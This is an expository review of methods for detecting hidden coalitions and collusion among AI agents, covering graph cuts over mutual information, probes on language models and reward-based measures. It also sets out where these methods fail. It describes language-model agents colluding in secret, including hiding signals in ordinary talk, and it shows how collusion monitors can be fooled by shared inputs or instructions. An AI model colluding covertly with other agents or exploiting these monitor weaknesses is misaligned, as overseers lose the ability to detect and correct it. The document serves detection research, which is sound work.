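To make a convincing case for a coalition, an observer would need to show that the members share a subtask and respond to one another. The observer could stop one crew and see whether the others adjust in a way that helps with the fire. Without such an intervention, all three kinds of evidence can come from agents that act independently.

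### Cutting a graph where it is weakest

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, look for coalitions in internal states alone. They measure the mutual information between agents, or how much one agent's internal state reveals about another's, which is zero if the two are independent. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the trained agents for 150 episodes and record the activity of each agent's hidden layer, which has 32 neurons.
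2. For each pair of agents, sample some neurons from each, sort their activity into eight bins, and estimate the mutual information from how often each combination of bins occurs. Average the results to get one number $M_{ij}$ for agents $i$ and $j$.
3. Treat the agents as the nodes of a graph, with $M_{ij}$ as the strength of the link between $i$ and $j$.
4. Divide the agents into two sets, $A$ and $B$, where the links are weakest.
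5. Repeat the division within each set to find smaller coalitions.

The fourth step needs a definition of "weakest". Simply minimising the total strength of the links between the sets, $\text{cut}(A,B)$, would often split off one agent with few links. The method therefore looks for a low normalised cut:

$$\text{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(A)} + \frac{\text{cut}(A,B)}{\text{vol}(B)}$$

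Here $\text{vol}(A)$ adds up the strengths of all the links of each agent in $A$. Suppose there are four agents, with links of 0.8 between agents 1 and 2 and between agents 3 and 4, and links of 0.1 between all other pairs. Each agent's links then add up to 1. These are the three kinds of division:

| Division | Cut | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 0.4 | 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.40 |
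| {1} and {2,3,4} | 1.0 | 1/1 + 1/3 = 1.33 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 1.8 | 1.8/2 + 1.8/2 = 1.80 |

Checking every division soon becomes impractical, so Berg and colleagues use a standard approximation. They compute the matrix

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} M D^{-1/2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ has each agent's total link strength on its diagonal. They then find the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler vector. Agents with positive entries go in one set and agents with negative entries in the other.

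In the example, $D$ is the identity matrix, so $L = I - M$. For $v = (1, 1, -1, -1)$, the first entry of $Lv$ is $1 - (0.8 - 0.1 - 0.1) = 0.4$, and the other entries work out the same way, so $Lv = 0.4v$. The four eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 1.8 and 1.8. Since 0.4 is the second smallest, $v$ is the Fiedler vector, and its signs give the division {1,2} and {3,4}.

The method returns a division even when there are no coalitions. If all six links were 1/3, every division would have a normalised cut of 4/3, and the computer would pick one arbitrarily. One can check for this by dividing the average link within the two sets by the average link between them. This ratio is 8 in the first example and 1 in the second.

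### Twelve agents in three groups

The main test has twelve agents in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. In each episode, an agent receives its own identity, one target shared by its group and another shared by its pair. It then picks one of four actions. Its reward is the fraction of its group that chose the group's most common action, plus 0.5 if both members of its pair chose the same action.

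After 20,000 episodes, the first cut separated one whole group from the other two in four of five runs and misplaced one agent in the fifth. Berg and colleagues also report that further cuts recovered all six pairs in every run. This seems to conflict with the fifth run, where the first cut separated the misplaced agent from its partner and no later cut could reunite them. Perhaps the later cuts started from the true groups instead of the recovered ones.

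In another experiment, agents 2 and 4 swapped groups at episode 10,000 of 25,000. The average reward dipped and recovered. Each agent's mutual information with its new group rose above that with its old one, and the cuts matched the new groups in all five runs. Berg and colleagues conclude that the method can detect a reorganisation that has no lasting effect on behaviour. But average reward is a coarse summary of behaviour. An observer who compared the agents' individual actions might well have noticed agent 2 starting to match its new group.

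The control experiment used twelve agents in three groups, and each agent learned alone. Each group had a fixed rule for turning inputs into actions, which its agents learned to copy. The agents exchanged no messages, and no agent's reward depended on another agent. Given the same input, agents in the same group agreed 98.4% of the time. Two standard clustering methods, applied to the actions, returned three coalitions that matched the groups perfectly. Berg and colleagues then gave every agent its own random input and measured the hidden states. The ratio of links within the sets to links between them was 1.01, and the cut didn't isolate any of the groups.

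They also tried the method on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, treating the model's internal activity at each of four names in a prompt as an "agent". When the prompts described two teams, the cut matched them in all five runs, and it followed a later reassignment equally well. When the prompts described one united team, the cut matched the earlier two-team division only once. Without team labels, the cut followed the interactions that the prompts described, but when labels and interactions conflicted, it followed the labels every time. A monitor based on this method might therefore recover the assigned teams instead of who works with whom. The four names were words in one text read by one model, so this wasn't a test of separate agents.

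### What the shared targets explain

The agents in the main test can't see each other and have no memory. With their weights fixed, only the targets vary from one episode to the next, so each hidden state is a function of the agent's two targets. Two hidden states can't share more information than the inputs that produce them:

$$I(H_i; H_j) \le I(X_i; X_j)$$

Here $H_i$ is agent $i$'s hidden state and $X_i$ its input. If the four values of each target are equally likely, knowing a target is worth two bits of information. That gives these limits:

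| Two agents | Targets in common | Most information their hidden states can share |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the same pair | group and pair | 4 bits |
| Same group, different pairs | group | 2 bits |
| Different groups | none | 0 bits |

Berg and colleagues found this pattern, with the strongest links inside pairs and weaker ones across the rest of the group. Training can change how strongly a network responds to its targets, but it can't create any other link between agents that never observe each other. The reward doesn't require agents to use the targets, so a group could earn full reward by always choosing action 1, and its members' hidden states could still share information about the target. Even untrained networks with random weights should show some of the pattern.

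The swap has the same problem. An agent that joins a new group also receives that group's target, so its hidden state becomes linked to its new group even if it learns nothing further.

The control doesn't rule out this explanation, because it removes the shared input. Agents that never interact and receive independent inputs have independent hidden states, whatever they have learned, so a correct measurement could hardly have found coalitions. When Berg and colleagues gave the control agents the same input, clear groups appeared in the hidden states too. They attribute this false result to common input and warn that mutual information alone can't distinguish common input from interaction. Yet their positive results come from agents with common inputs. The comparison with behavioural clustering is also uneven, because it used actions produced with shared inputs but hidden states produced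 with separate ones.

### Separating common input from cooperation

Two easy checks would help. The first is to apply the method to the twelve agents before training. The second is to measure the hidden states immediately after the swap, before the agents' weights change. If the new groups are already visible at that point, the inputs explain them.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare brain activity between people. Burgess (2013), in *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies*, paired recordings of people who had been measured separately. Common measures still found connections between them, because people under the same experimental conditions had similar brain activity. *Analytical pipeline optimisation in developmental fNIRS hyperscanning data*, a study of mothers and children, describes a control called partner scrambling, which pairs each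 child with another child's mother who did the same task. This should weaken any link that depends on the real partner.

The equivalent for trained agents is to combine agent 1's hidden state from one episode with agent 2's from another episode with the same targets. In Berg and colleagues' main test, this should change nothing apart from sampling noise, because the targets account for all the shared information.

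Showing that the method can detect cooperation requires agents that can observe each other's moves. Suppose four such agents also have memory. Agents 1 and 2 earn reward for coordinating, as do agents 3 and 4, but agents 1 and 3 receive one target while agents 2 and 4 receive another. Splitting the agents into {1,2} and {3,4} would match the cooperating pairs, while splitting them into {1,3} and {2,4} would match the pairs with the same input. The experimenter could then force agent 1 to make an unexpected move and see whether agent 2's hidden state and actions change in response.

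Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, come closest to such a test. They trained two agents with separate recurrent networks: an explorer that earned reward for visiting new tiles, and a chaser that also earned reward for colliding with the explorer. As the agents learned to interact, their networks developed patterns of activity that rose and fell together. Agents trained without the collision reward had almost none of these patterns, even when they received the same visual input. Those agents had no reason to pay attention to a partner, so the result doesn't completely rule out common input as the cause, but it shows that similar visual input alone isn't enough to produce the shared patterns.

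The researchers then removed the ten strongest shared patterns from the chaser's network. The chaser collided with the explorer less often and lost sight of it more often. Removing a similar amount of random activity had no significant effect. This is much better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the chaser was using the shared activity. But the two agents were opponents, so linked internal states can show that agents are interacting without showing that they are on the same side.

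### Instructions as a common input

Detecting secret collusion between language models is a similar problem. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and combine the scores of all the agents in a group. They measure success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluding case above a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing. After training on committee discussions, their best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00 on a card game in which the colluders hid signals in ordinary talk. The probes transferred only partly to collusion that the agents had not been instructed to carry out.

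In the committee discussions, colluders had secret instructions and honest agents didn't, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) added agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them. A probe of the published type couldn't tell colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A probe trained with refusers as negative examples reached 1.00, but it fell to 0.61 when the researchers replayed the same messages without the instructions.

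Another probe was trained on agents that all had the same prompt, with the instructions removed, and chose for themselves whether to collude. It still separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73. Internal states therefore seem to contain some information about the decision itself, though much less than the first scores suggested.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) describes a method that needs no labelled examples. It translates each agent's internal activity into weighted words and looks for concepts that two agents share more with each other than with the rest, which removes anything common to the whole team. Averaged over four models, the AUROC was 0.921 when agents had the same role, but only 0.519 in scenarios where their roles differed and the method used a single observation of each agent. Honest agents with related roles also share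 concepts, so the method would probably work poorly on a team of specialists. The colluding pairs also shared private instructions, so Mohsin and Rahman's objection may apply here too.

### Evidence from rewards and from larger sets

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses agents' rewards to look for collusion. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own action. Coalition advantage is the average regret of outsiders minus the average regret of members, so it is positive when members come closer, on average, than outsiders to the most they could have earned.

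In one experiment, two agents had a secret channel but weren't asked to collude. Coalition advantage rose for 11 of 19 language models, but about half would show a rise by chance if the channel had no effect. When the prompt told the pair to maximise its own reward, coalition advantage rose for 15. Some agents wrote messages planning to collude but then took ordinary actions, so conversations alone can be misleading. Calculating coalition advantage requires a list of members, so it can only test coalitions that are already suspected.

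Methods that compare agents in pairs can also miss a coalition of three. Suppose crews 1 and 2 each choose the warehouse or the shed at random, and crew 3 goes to the warehouse if they chose differently and to the shed if they chose the same. Knowing one crew's choice doesn't help predict either of the others, but any two choices determine the third. If the hidden states followed the same pattern, the graph used by Berg and colleagues would have no links.

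Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests sets of three. Ten language-model agents guess numbers that must add up to a hidden target, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. For each trio, Riedl measures how much better the three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error than the best pair's guesses do:

$$G_3 = I_3 - \max(I_{12}, I_{13}, I_{23})$$

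$I_3$ is the information from all three agents, and $I_{12}$ is the information from agents 1 and 2. A third agent can add information without coordinating, so a positive $G_3$ isn't enough to show coordination. Riedl subtracts an equal share of the target from every guess, which removes one common influence, and compares the results with shuffled data. Groups given plain instructions showed little coordination between agents. Agents given distinct personas and prompted to think about what the others might do made complementary guesses.
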